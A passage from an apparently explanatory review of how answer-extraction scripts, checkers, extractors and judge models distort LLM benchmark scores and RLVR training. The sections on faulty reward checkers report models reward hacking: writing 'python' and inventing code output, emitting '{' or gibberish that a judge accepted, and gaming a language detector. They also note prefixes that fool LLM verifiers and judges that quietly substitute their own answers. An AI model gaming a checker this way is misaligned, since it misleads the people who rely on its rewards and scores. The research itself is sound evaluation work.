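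Llama's accuracy also varied by pattern, at 76.5% when the script took the last number as the label and 83.4% when it matched "the answer is". False extractions may explain part of the gap, but the responses without a clear closing phrase may also have been cut off or have involved harder problems. Someone would have to read the responses to separate these causes.

The fallback also depends on the type of answer. On MATH, where answers can be algebraic expressions, Qian and He accepted only a boxed answer. No box appeared in 2.6% of Qwen's responses, 4.9% of Tülu's and 27.7% of Llama's. If these responses count as wrong, Qwen's accuracy is 89.8% and Llama's is 47.0%, a gap of 43 points. Among boxed answers alone, their accuracy is about 92% and 65%, a gap of 27 points. The smaller gap may be an understatement, since Llama may have left out the box more often on problems it couldn't solve.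 In a later experiment on 500 MATH problems, they prompted a final answer by adding "Final answer:" and the opening of a box. Llama's failure rate was then about 1% with a reasoning limit of 1,024 tokens.

Recording which pattern supplied each label is an easy way to notice such differences, and it requires no answer key. Nowak and colleagues did this for their own version of the MMLU-Pro script, which searches for the full text of an option. The first pattern caught more than 95% of responses from most of the 13 models, but only 73% and 84% from two DeepSeek models. They read the failures and found that the main cause was formatting, such as missing spaces. An evaluator who adds a new model should check how many responses each pattern catches and read a sample from every pattern, including the first, because the script never tries the fallback on a response that the first pattern has mislabeled.

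## Published results that parsing errors changed

Leaderboards and papers sometimes publish scores before anyone has checked the labels against the responses. In several cases, researchers later rescored the models, and the new scores reordered a ranking or removed most of a reported improvement.

### DROP and the full stop

In 2023, Hugging Face added the reading test DROP to its public leaderboard of open models. A model has to find facts in a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate with them. DROP's F1 score measures how much the response's words overlap with the correct answer's. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. This mismatch prompted an investigation, and Hugging Face's article *Open LLM Leaderboard* describes two faults in the scoring.

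One error was in the normalisation, which converted numbers to a standard form. The 10 in the answer key became 10.0, but the program did not recognise a number followed by a line break. If a response gave 10 and then started a new line, the number stayed "10" and did not match "10.0".

The other error was a rule that ended every response at the first full stop. It cut 12.25 to 12, and a close look at five models found no correct decimal answers. When the answer was a whole number, the rule let the response run too long. The better models imitated the examples in the prompt, so they wrote the answer, started a new line and invented the next passage until they reached a full stop. The extra words lowered their F1.

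Hugging Face tried cutting the stored responses at the first line break instead. DROP scores then agreed well with the other tests, but this could not restore the digits missing after a decimal point. A proper fix required regenerating more than half of the responses, and the leaderboard update that introduced DROP had already taken eight years of GPU time. Hugging Face removed the test. The faulty program had closely followed DROP's official scoring code, so using the official code did not prevent the errors.

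### Scoring 3,751 models again

Another test on the leaderboard, MATH-Hard, consists of the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH. Its prompt showed five solved examples that ended with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scorer looked for that wording and marked any response without it as wrong. The leaderboard's staff became suspicious because Qwen models scored far below the figures their developer had reported. In February 2025, the staff replaced the scorer with a new program, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives the results.

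Math-Verify is an equivalence checker. It converts both answers into mathematical objects and tests whether the objects are equal, whereas string matching compares characters. For example, it can subtract 0.5 from 1/2 and get zero, or compare the members of two sets regardless of order. It can't compare the answers if the conversion fails.

The old scorer already converted answers from text into mathematical expressions, using the algebra library SymPy. Math-Verify finds answers in more places, converts more notations and compares more kinds of mathematical object than the old scorer does.

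| Stage | Text | Old scorer | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars" | Nothing | 5 |
| Converting it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | The whole equation |
| Converting it | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Nothing | Two joined intervals |
| Comparing it | 1/3 and 0.333333 | Different | Equal |
| Comparing it | k = 1 and 1 | Different | Equal |

The average score rose by 4.66 points, but the gain was uneven. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. On the overall leaderboard, which also includes other tests, the top four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

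The new scores show that the old program missed many answers, but we can't tell from them how many Math-Verify still misses, because Hugging Face did not report a comparison with human labels. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested Math-Verify by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Any rejection was an error, so the test needed no human labels. Math-Verify's default setting accepted 79.9% of the rewrites, and its setting for plain expressions accepted 53.8%. A string-matching program from DeepSeek accepted 95.2%.

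Xin scored each program only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, and real responses contain those kinds in different proportions, so this order is not a ranking of the programs. On square roots, the string matcher wrongly rejected 35.1% of rewrites, while Math-Verify's default setting wrongly rejected 0.2%. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default setting's errors, so an evaluator could probably avoid most of those errors by removing these characters from the ends of both answers before comparing them.

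### Security benchmarks in 2026

Stopping rules and strict matching were still causing large errors in September 2026. Berriche and colleagues, whose comparison of letter probabilities with written answers appears above, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They reconstructed each benchmark's procedure from its documentation and from its released code, ran ten models, and varied one setting at a time where they could. For settings that apply after generation, they rescored the stored responses, so any difference came from the scoring alone. The documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they examined.

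RedSage-Bench, one of the eight, reports several scores for the same responses without naming a main one. Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in security, scored 0.3% under exact match, where the response has to equal the correct answer, and 80.0% under prefix match, where it only has to begin with the correct answer. The median gap between extraction rules among the eight affected models was 1.3 points, so someone who tried both rules on a typical model would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

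In CTI-Bench, models rate the severity of software flaws with a CVSS vector, a standard string of codes. The prompt includes an instruction to put the vector on the last line, but the released script takes the last vector anywhere in the response. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same responses. The results differed on 30.4% of the model–question pairs where at least one rule found a vector, and on 96.5% of the pairs for the model Primus-Merged.

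The official accuracy formula for another CTI-Bench task excludes unreadable responses. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so its official accuracy was 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. With a standardised prompt and a language model reading the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%, so neither of the other figures was a useful measure of its ability.

Two more errors began before extraction. RedSage-Bench ended each response at the first line break, the rule that had helped with DROP. Qwen3.6 starts with a reasoning passage, so the rule left nothing to score. Removing the rule and allowing enough room for the reasoning gave the written-answer score of 85.9% mentioned earlier. SecEval allowed five tokens per response, but the service the researchers used to run GPT-5.4 rejects limits below 16, so every request failed. The script then searched the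 error messages for answer letters, and some happened to match the key, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

To correct the scores, Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks through one standardised procedure. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On the computer security questions from MMLU, all four security-specialised models fell by three to seven places. That test has only 100 questions, and the new procedure also changed prompts and generation settings, so extraction errors explain only part of the movement. Still, a specialised model's lead on the old ranking was poor evidence for choosing it.

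### When learning the format looks like learning to reason

Extraction errors can also distort comparisons of a model before and after training. The Greek study withdrew its claim of forgetting because retraining had made the models worse at following the answer format. Training can also make a model better at following the format, which then looks like better reasoning.

Parsing errors are a particular risk with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains reasoning models on automatically checked answers. If the checking program accepts only boxed answers, the model learns to box its answers. An evaluation script that also reads only boxed answers will then count the trained model's "\boxed{B}" but miss the original model's "The correct answer is B".

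In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised the problem in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They examined seven popular papers, some of which reported that models got better at mathematics after training with random rewards, on a single example or on their own confidence. Most of the papers gave the untrained models much lower scores than official or standardised evaluations of the same models did. In quite a few cases, even the trained model's score was below the official or standardised score for the untrained one.

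One of the papers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on 500 MATH problems before training and gained 21.4 points from training with random rewards. The untrained model scored 64.3% in a standardised evaluation, so about 15 points of the gain could have come from a low starting score. But this comparison mixes two evaluations, and a better evaluation might have raised the trained model's score too. Possible causes of the low starting scores include the sampling temperature, the output limit and the answer format. The essay is good evidence that the papers had not established their gains, but it can't show how much of each gain was real. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and individual responses so that others could find out.

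### How much of the gain is format

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, used released models to measure the effect directly. Lyu generated responses from each base model and its RLVR-trained successor and scored the same text with several extraction rules. Four of the rules came from public code. A fifth, written for the study, accepted an explicitly stated answer whether it was in a box or in the text. The share of the gain due to format is

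format share = (g_reported − g_fixed) / g_reported

where g_reported is the gain under a public rule and g_fixed is the gain under Lyu's rule. The table shows the gains for Qwen2.5-7B on 500 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge test.

| Rule | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|
| Last box only (two of the public rules) | 30.6 |
| Stated answer, in a box or in the text (Lyu's rule) | 9.8 |
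| Box first, then letters in the text | 1.0 |
| A line with "Answer:" and a letter | −1.8 |

Under the box-only rules, format accounts for 20.8 of the 30.6 points, or 68%. The remaining 9.8 points are an overestimate, because Lyu's rule missed some of the base model's answers, mostly options written on their own line. The loss in the last row is also an artefact, because trained models put their answers in boxes and that rule does not search boxes.

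Lyu then pooled 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three general multiple-choice tests. The models had trained on mathematics, so a gain on these tests would suggest that what they learned carried over to other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points under the public rules and 4.0 under Lyu's rule. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain (95% interval 77% to 87%). No person read the responses, but when language models read a sample of them, the share was 77%.

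The estimate depends heavily on the extraction rule and the prompt. Most of the format gain came from rules that check the box first, and Lyu applied those rules to tests that their authors had not used them for. With the public rule that also reads letters in the text, the share was 56%. The developers of most of these models had built their own evaluation on that rule's code, so the 82% estimate does not apply to their published results. A different prompt lowered the share for one model on MMLU from 88% to 31%. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with another method, the share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. Its base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, so training could do little to improve the format.

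Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained models and tested them on GSM8K. Their strict rule required a number after "####", while their lenient rule fell back on the last number in the response.

| Model | Strict score before (%) | Strict score after (%) | Lenient gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 4.6 |
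| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | 4.1 |

Training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 64.3 points under the strict rule and 4.6 under the lenient one. Rewording the prompt, without training, raised its strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%. When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers without requiring the marker, the average strict gain over three training runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3.

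Chang and colleagues also had two people read a sample of the responses. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the estimated real gain was 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how unclear cases are counted. The sample was small, and the 95% interval runs from −27 to +30 points. The interval for the strict gain minus the real gain starts at 33.9 points, so more than half of the 64-point strict gain did not reflect better answers. A small real gain is likely, but the human labels don't prove it. The lenient gains also grew with longer training, which suggests that the models were learning more than the marker.

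Training a model to use one answer format can cause parsing errors in later evaluations that expect another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B used the "####" marker in 95% of its responses when the prompt asked for it. After training that rewarded boxed answers, this share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose slightly in the fifth. A script that looks for "####" would make those four models seem worse at mathematics than they are. Such a script can also misgrade responses that contain the marker. In one test of a model trained to use it, 67 of 500 responses had the correct value in a box and a wrong one after the marker. In one of them, the model worked out −50 and then wrote "#### 50".

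### Scripts that decide the reward

When a checker supplies the reward in training, its errors affect both the model and the model's score. It may reject a correct response (a false negative) or reward a wrong one (a false positive). Rule-based checkers mostly produce false negatives. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on mathematical answers. More than 99% of the responses they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct responses on average and 22% on the hardest set. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

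Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *TinyV* that two language models judged 38.5% of about 226,000 responses to be correct after a rule-based checker had marked them all wrong. The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the answer or the key. The 38.5% is compatible with the 14%, which is a share of the correct responses rather than of the rejected ones. If 80 of 100 responses are correct and the checker rejects 14% of those, it rejects about 11 correct responses along with the 20 wrong ones, so about 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

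Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. One program in Xin's audit allowed a relative error of one in ten thousand, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. For example, 10,001 passed for 10,000. This program would give a model the same reward whether or not it got the last digit of a large number right.

Language models used as checkers recover many answers that rules miss, but some responses can cause them to accept wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% for responses that open with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". These responses were designed to mislead, so the rates are not typical of ordinary text. Training may still lead a model to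 exploit the same weaknesses, because it reinforces any response that is rewarded.

### What each error teaches the model

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added faults to a perfect checker and used it to train small models on decimal arithmetic.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
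| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response with the word "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response with the word "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The models avoided the false negatives by changing how they wrote. When the checker rejected English answers, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. The models still had to solve the problems to earn a reward.

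False negatives waste training data. Common methods generate several responses to each problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the checker rejects the whole group, the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in training, Xu and colleagues' checker rejected every response to 50% of problems, while language models checking the responses rejected every one for only 35%. If a checker always rejects one kind of answer and the model cannot rephrase it, the model may never learn to solve problems that have that kind of answer.

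When a checker accepts wrong answers, a model can earn the reward without solving the problem. Saying "Certainly" did not interfere with the arithmetic, so the models kept some of their skill. The word "python" led them to write code and invent its output, and the checker rewarded the invented numbers. A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much damage it would do. One version accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse models, probably because it kept pushing their estimates in one direction.

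Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure with a more realistic checker. They first used a small language model to recheck the responses that the rules had rejected. A model trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. They then trained the checker on labelled examples, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses. After about 450 training steps with the improved checker, rewards rose sharply while real accuracy fell. The model being trained had learned to submit a single "{" or long gibberish, which the checker accepted. A different checker that classified responses without writing out reasoning first did not fail this way.

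Cai and colleagues try to correct for the errors instead of removing them. If ρ₀ is the false-positive rate and ρ₁ the false-negative rate, they replace the observed reward R, which is 0 or 1, with

R̂ = (R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With ρ₀ = 0.05 and ρ₁ = 0.20, an accepted response receives a reward of 1.27 and a rejected one −0.07. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07 ≈ 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. In the experiments, training with such corrections gave results close to those of training with a perfect checker.

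The formula assumes that the error rates do not depend on what the model writes. Cai and colleagues found that their corrections still helped when they relaxed this assumption, but correction is harder when a model learns to exploit a false positive. In several of Egashira and colleagues' runs, the false-positive rate rose almost to 1. At that rate, an accepted response provides almost no information, and no correction can recover it. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step rescued most of the runs that had stopped improving. In the "python" run, accuracy still collapsed at that frequency, and Egashira and colleagues prevented the collapse only by using the perfect checker at every second step.

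## Using another model to read the answer

Evaluators often have a second language model read the responses, because a script that fits one model's phrasing can fail on another's. The second model can usually match "It is the fornix" to option D without a rule for that wording. It costs more than a script, and because it may be able to answer the question itself, it can return its own answer instead of the one in the response.

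The three common designs differ in what the reading model receives and returns.

| Design | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Question, options and response | A label, such as C or "no valid answer" |
| Judge | Question, response and the key's answer | Right or wrong |
| Second prompt | The original prompt and response, then a cue such as "Answer:" | A short final answer |

With an extractor, the comparison with the answer key is a later step, so the evaluator can see which wrong options a model picked and can rescore everything if the key has a mistake. A judge's verdict allows neither, but a judge can handle names and formulas that have many acceptable wordings. The second prompt normally goes to the model under test.

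### Asking the model again

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues got models to reason by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. The reasoning had no fixed ending, so they ran the model a second time with the question, the reasoning and a cue such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". They still needed a parser to clean up the result. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) used the same procedure with GPT-3, and its cue for mathematics was "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

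Jo and colleagues revived the idea for reasoning models in 2025, calling it Answer Regeneration. The model receives the original prompt, its own earlier output and the cue "Answer:", with its reasoning mode off. On multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can then compare the probabilities of the answer letters. This method usually requires the model to answer without written steps, but here the steps are already in the prompt.

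The table shows accuracy on MMLU. The first column of scores uses whichever extraction rule worked best for each model. In the last two columns, Gemma-3-1B or Qwen3-32B did the second step for every model, so the Qwen3-32B row has the same figure twice.

| Model under test | Best rule (%) | Regeneration by the same model (%) | By Gemma-3-1B (%) | By Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
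| Qwen3-14B | 83.8 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 83.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 72.1 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 82.6 |

Regeneration by the same model beat the best rule by 1.2 to 5.0 points. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which Jo and colleagues treat as evidence for the method. This evidence is weak, because a method can produce the expected ranking and still get many labels wrong.

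In a better test, Jo and colleagues took 300 responses on which the rule and regeneration disagreed, all from three of the models. They read the reasoning in each response and labelled the answer it led to. Regeneration matched their labels far more often than the rule did. However, the results leave out responses with no definite answer or with several, which are the ones where a second prompt is most likely to produce a new answer.

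In a similar check of disagreements on GSM8K, the mathematics test, regeneration was right in 16.3% of them and the rule in 6.1%, so in most cases neither was right. Regeneration did not always score higher, since Qwen3-8B scored 91.1% with it and 91.9% with the best rule.

### A second chance to answer

One objection to regeneration is that the model must sometimes solve the question again instead of reporting its earlier answer. Jo and colleagues list it as an advantage that regeneration returns an answer even when the reasoning hit the output limit before reaching one. But if the response committed to no answer, that label is a false extraction. Such responses were few, but there were enough to matter when the whole gain is 1.2 points.

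The results for Gemma-3-1B suggest that most of the larger gains are real. A model that small knows too little to answer many MMLU questions reliably, yet with its labels Qwen3-32B kept 4.8 of the 5.0 points it had gained over the best rule, and R1-Qwen3-8B kept 2.7 of 3.1. Qwen3-8B kept only 0.4 of 1.2.

Stronger readers raised the scores of weaker models, which supports the objection. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it read its own responses and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B read them. Unfinished responses probably explain only part of this difference. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answers 72.2% of MMLU questions correctly and R1-Llama-8B answers 53.0%. If each reader answered the 6.7% of questions that R1-Llama-8B had left unfinished, and did so at those rates, that would account for about 1.3 of the 3.7 points. The rest could come from better reading or from replacing wrong answers with right ones,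 and the scores are not enough to tell which.

Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps because they regard the final answer as part of what the test should measure. This prevents a strong model from helping a weak one when it reads the answer, but the score then measures the model's performance with a second prompt. An evaluator who wants the answer given in the first response can use a small model to read it and record unfinished responses as missing.

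### Trained extractors and human readers

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a family of models, *xFinder*, specifically for extraction, using questions paired with responses and the answers those responses gave. A version with about 500 million parameters extracted 93.42% of answers correctly in a test of generalisation. xFinder can also return "[No valid answer]".

Molfese and colleagues compared two versions of xFinder with human readers. Eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, under four prompts: the plain question, a request to reason step by step, a required format such as "Answer: C", and five solved examples. Four people then labelled 1,000 of the responses, divided evenly among the prompts. All four read the same 200, and each read another 200 alone. The table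 shows agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, multiplied by 100. The last row shows agreement between the people.

| Method | Plain question | Step by step | Required format | Solved examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 92.5 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 | 86.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
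| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 95.2 |
| Human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

When the prompt fixed the format or showed examples, regular expressions did about as well as xFinder, a trained extractor. The researchers had adjusted the 18 patterns to sample outputs, which made them a strong baseline. On free text, xFinder was four to six points better, so a trained extractor can be worth using there. The larger version of xFinder had no clear advantage over the smaller one, since with about 250 responses per prompt, the gaps between them amount to a few responses.

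People agreed with one another almost as well on step-by-step responses as on formatted ones, but xFinder's agreement with people fell by eight to nine points. People could therefore still read the step-by-step responses, and the drop came from the extractor. All the models were small and could write at most 512 tokens, so the table does not show how well xFinder would handle the much longer output of a current reasoning model.

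### Easier extraction or better answers

Agreement was higher with a required format, but requiring one can lower accuracy by an amount that depends on the subject. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the models did best with the two prompts that left the format free. Accuracy measured with xFinder was 2.5 points higher with the plain question than with the required format in these subjects, and 1.7 points higher across all of MMLU-Redux. In the humanities, scores were similar under every prompt, though slightly higher with solved examples. Molfese and colleagues suggest that humanities questions mostly require recall.

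Accuracy on MMLU-Redux was only 0.6 points higher when the answer came after about 1,000 characters instead of about 100.

Part of the 2.5-point advantage may come from the extractor, although Molfese and colleagues argue that the true science scores may be even higher because extraction from free text is still imperfect. In their error analysis, xFinder and the human readers disagreed mainly because xFinder had assigned a letter to responses that the readers had marked as having no valid answer. Such an error can never lower a score, and it raises the score whenever the letter matches the key.

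### Responses that contradict themselves

xFinder made errors most often on two kinds of response. In the first, the reasoning supports one option but the response ends with another, as in the earlier example of the Venus figurines. In the second, the response presents several options in turn as correct. Molfese and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to create such responses, checked them by hand and kept 1,000 of each kind. The correct label for all of them was "[No valid answer]".

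The larger xFinder gave that label to 1.9% of the responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer and to 10.9% of those with several answers. The smaller one gave it to 0.6% and 0.9%. The researchers constructed these cases, so the rates do not measure how often contradictions occur in ordinary output.

The 1.9% also depends on what counts as a committed answer. Unlike Molfese and colleagues, *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a collection of synthetic science texts for training models, prompts its extractor for the corrected or final answer when a response contains several. By that rule, an extractor that returns the last stated letter of a contradictory response is correct. Responses that endorse four options without settling on one are a clearer failure, since a careful reader could not pick a letter under either rule.

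### How an extractor comes to solve the question

An extractor reads the question, the options and the response, then assigns a probability to each possible label. A clear final statement in the response usually determines which label is most probable. Otherwise, the extractor may answer the question itself, because its underlying model learned to answer questions with listed options.

Fine-tuning may not remove this tendency. When the response in a training example is correct, the letter it states is also the correct answer to the question. The extractor can then get the example right by either reading the response or solving the question, and training reinforces both. Only examples with wrong or empty responses train it to read rather than solve.

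Molfese and colleagues tested directly whether xFinder was solving the question itself instead of extracting the answer from the response. They wrote three ambiguous texts, none of which selected an option, and gave them to xFinder as responses to the MMLU-Redux questions. It should have returned "[No valid answer]" every time.

| Ambiguous text | Larger xFinder gave a letter (%) | Letter was correct (%) | Smaller xFinder gave a letter (%) | Letter was correct (%) |
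|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.9 | 68.2 | 45.7 | 29.3 |
| B | 54.0 | 69.6 | 43.2 | 28.0 |
| C | 15.3 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 23.1 |

The smaller model's letters were right about as often as random guesses among four options, but the larger model's were right about 70% of the time, so it was solving the questions itself. With text A, the larger model would have marked 40% of these empty responses correct. A more capable extractor can therefore inflate scores more, because the answers it invents are more often right.

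The simplest remedy is to tell the extracting model not to solve the question itself. The *QVAC Genesis III* prompt includes "DO NOT solve the question yourself" and provides the label NO_ANSWER. *REST* (2025), which tests reasoning models on several problems in one response, gave Gemma-3-27B a similar instruction and asked for "None" when the response gave no answer to a problem. In ten comparisons, scores were 0.3 to 5.0 points higher with this extractor than with rules. No human labels were included, so some of the extra points may come from answers that Gemma supplied itself. The researchers considered the improvement modest and kept the rules as their default.

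Another remedy is to hide the question from the extractor. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) reports that its extractor, GPT-4o, occasionally answered the question itself when a response was unclear. The paper then gave GPT-4o only the response. Its limit of 150 tokens probably cut off many step-by-step answers, which would have made unclear responses more common.

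However, an extractor that sees only the response cannot match "the fornix" to a letter. Showing it the options without the question solves that, but the extractor might then choose an answer itself. Molfese and colleagues cite work in which models did well on multiple-choice tests from the options alone. An evaluator can find out how serious this problem is by giving the extractor blank and unfinished responses and counting the letters it returns.

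### Judges that see the key

A judge needs less skill than an extractor if the reference answer is short, because it only has to decide whether the response agrees with that answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small judge, a BERT-style encoder with 210 million parameters that classifies text instead of generating it. They trained it on about a million combinations of question, response and reference answer, using verdicts from Nvidia's Nemotron-Super, which had also supplied the reference labels for their test of scripts. The table shows how often each method matched Nemotron's verdicts, averaged over the 36 models in the study.

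| Type of test | Script (%) | BERT judge (%) | Script, with the BERT judge for blanks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 73.0 | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 93.9 | 89.9 |

Using the judge only when the script found no answer saved computation but recovered just a small part of the improvement. Most of the script's errors came from responses where it found an answer but failed to match it to the key, and those responses never went to the judge.

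On MMLU, the BERT judge was right on 98.5% of responses, compared with 98.6% for Qwen3-14B, a general model almost 70 times its size. Qwen3-0.6B scored 50.2% without special training and 94.3% after training on the same data, so small general models need training to judge well. The larger judges were no more accurate when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

These figures probably overstate the BERT judge's performance a little, because its training and its test both used Nemotron's labels, so any mistake it copied counted as correct. Human readers disagreed with 2.5% of those labels, so differences of a point or two between judges mean little. The judge's lead of 7 to 16 points over the script is much more reliable.

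Removing the question from the judge's input lowered its accuracy by 5.0 points on the passage tests and by 0.4 points on multiple choice, and did not change it on mathematics. An evaluator can therefore leave out the question for multiple choice and mathematics with almost no loss of accuracy.

### When the judge disagrees with the key

A judge can also rely on its own knowledge instead of the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges whether responses matched the new reference. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges typically erred by rejecting a response that matched the reference exactly. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

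Reasoning models were much less prone to it. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% and the reasoning version from 99.0% to 85.2%, while GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Scores barely fell when the wrong reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could do the task.

Real answer keys are rarely this implausible, and grading accuracy fell less when the replacement answers were plausible. But real keys do contain mistakes and go out of date. If a judge model grades against its own answer instead of the key and doesn't report it, the score no longer measures agreement with the key, and the evaluator loses a chance to notice that the key is wrong.

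### Pattern matching on questionnaires

A script can do better than a trained classifier. In *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several encoders to match models' responses to the options of questionnaires written for people. Their rule-based method, which searches the response for the text of the options, outperformed the best encoder across three datasets.

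This is compatible with the success of the BERT judge, which had the correct answer in its input and only had to return right or wrong. A questionnaire has no correct answer, so the classifier has to choose among all the options. These are often fixed phrases such as "strongly agree", which a language model is likely to repeat word for word. Evaluators working with questionnaires should therefore try matching the option text before training a classifier.

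### When the text and the verdict conflict

Most disagreements between scripts and judge models disappear when the prompt asks for an explicit verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, had 68 models look for security flaws in pairs made up of a flawed function and its repaired version. A model got credit for a pair only if it flagged the flawed version and cleared the repaired one. Each response had to start with "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable" and then give a short justification. A script read the verdict line, and three open models judged what the full analysis concluded, without seeing the code separately.

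When a response had a verdict line, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B agreed with it on 99.9% of responses for the median model, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 96.8%. Replacing the script with a judge changed the median score by 0.1 points, but individual models lost as many as 11 points or gained as many as 17.

A version of gpt-oss-20b that had been altered not to refuse requests gained the most. Its verdict lines labelled both functions vulnerable in 99% of pairs. The judges' labels matched only 63% to 66% of these lines, because the text below them often gave a different conclusion. Using the judges' labels raised the model's score from 0.6% to between 16% and 18%. Putting the verdict before the justification may have contributed to the mismatch.

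The choice of judge also affected the score. GPT-5.2 scored 11.1% with the script and 6.4% when gpt-oss-120b read its responses. When that judge disagreed with the script, it almost always changed "not vulnerable" to "vulnerable". Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend scoring the verdict line with a script and reporting how often a judge disagrees with the script.

Each judge also read about 5,200 responses that had no verdict line. It labeled 44% to 57% of them "vulnerable" and nearly all the rest "not vulnerable", and left at most 0.3% unlabeled. Grok-4.3, which judged a smaller set, marked all 86 empty responses "not vulnerable". The prompt made this likely because it required a JSON field that could only be true or false. A third value for "no conclusion" would at least have let the judges report that there was nothing to read.

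The script missed some answers that were readable. Ministral-3-8B put its verdict in bold, so the script missed it for 14.1% of functions. A pattern that allowed for the bold markup reduced this to 0.5% and raised the model's score from 8.3% to 11.4% without a judge. Another model wrote "Correct Answer: vulnerable", a format left over from its training, and the judges raised its score from 7% to 12%.

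### Parsing the judge's own output

A judge also writes text, so a script has to extract its verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which twelve judges choose the better of two responses in seven languages. The judges followed the required format exactly in 76.9% of their outputs, and a more tolerant parser recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. The share ranged from 62.7% for Phi-4-mini to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted missing verdicts as errors, so a weak judge's poor result is partly due to failed extraction.

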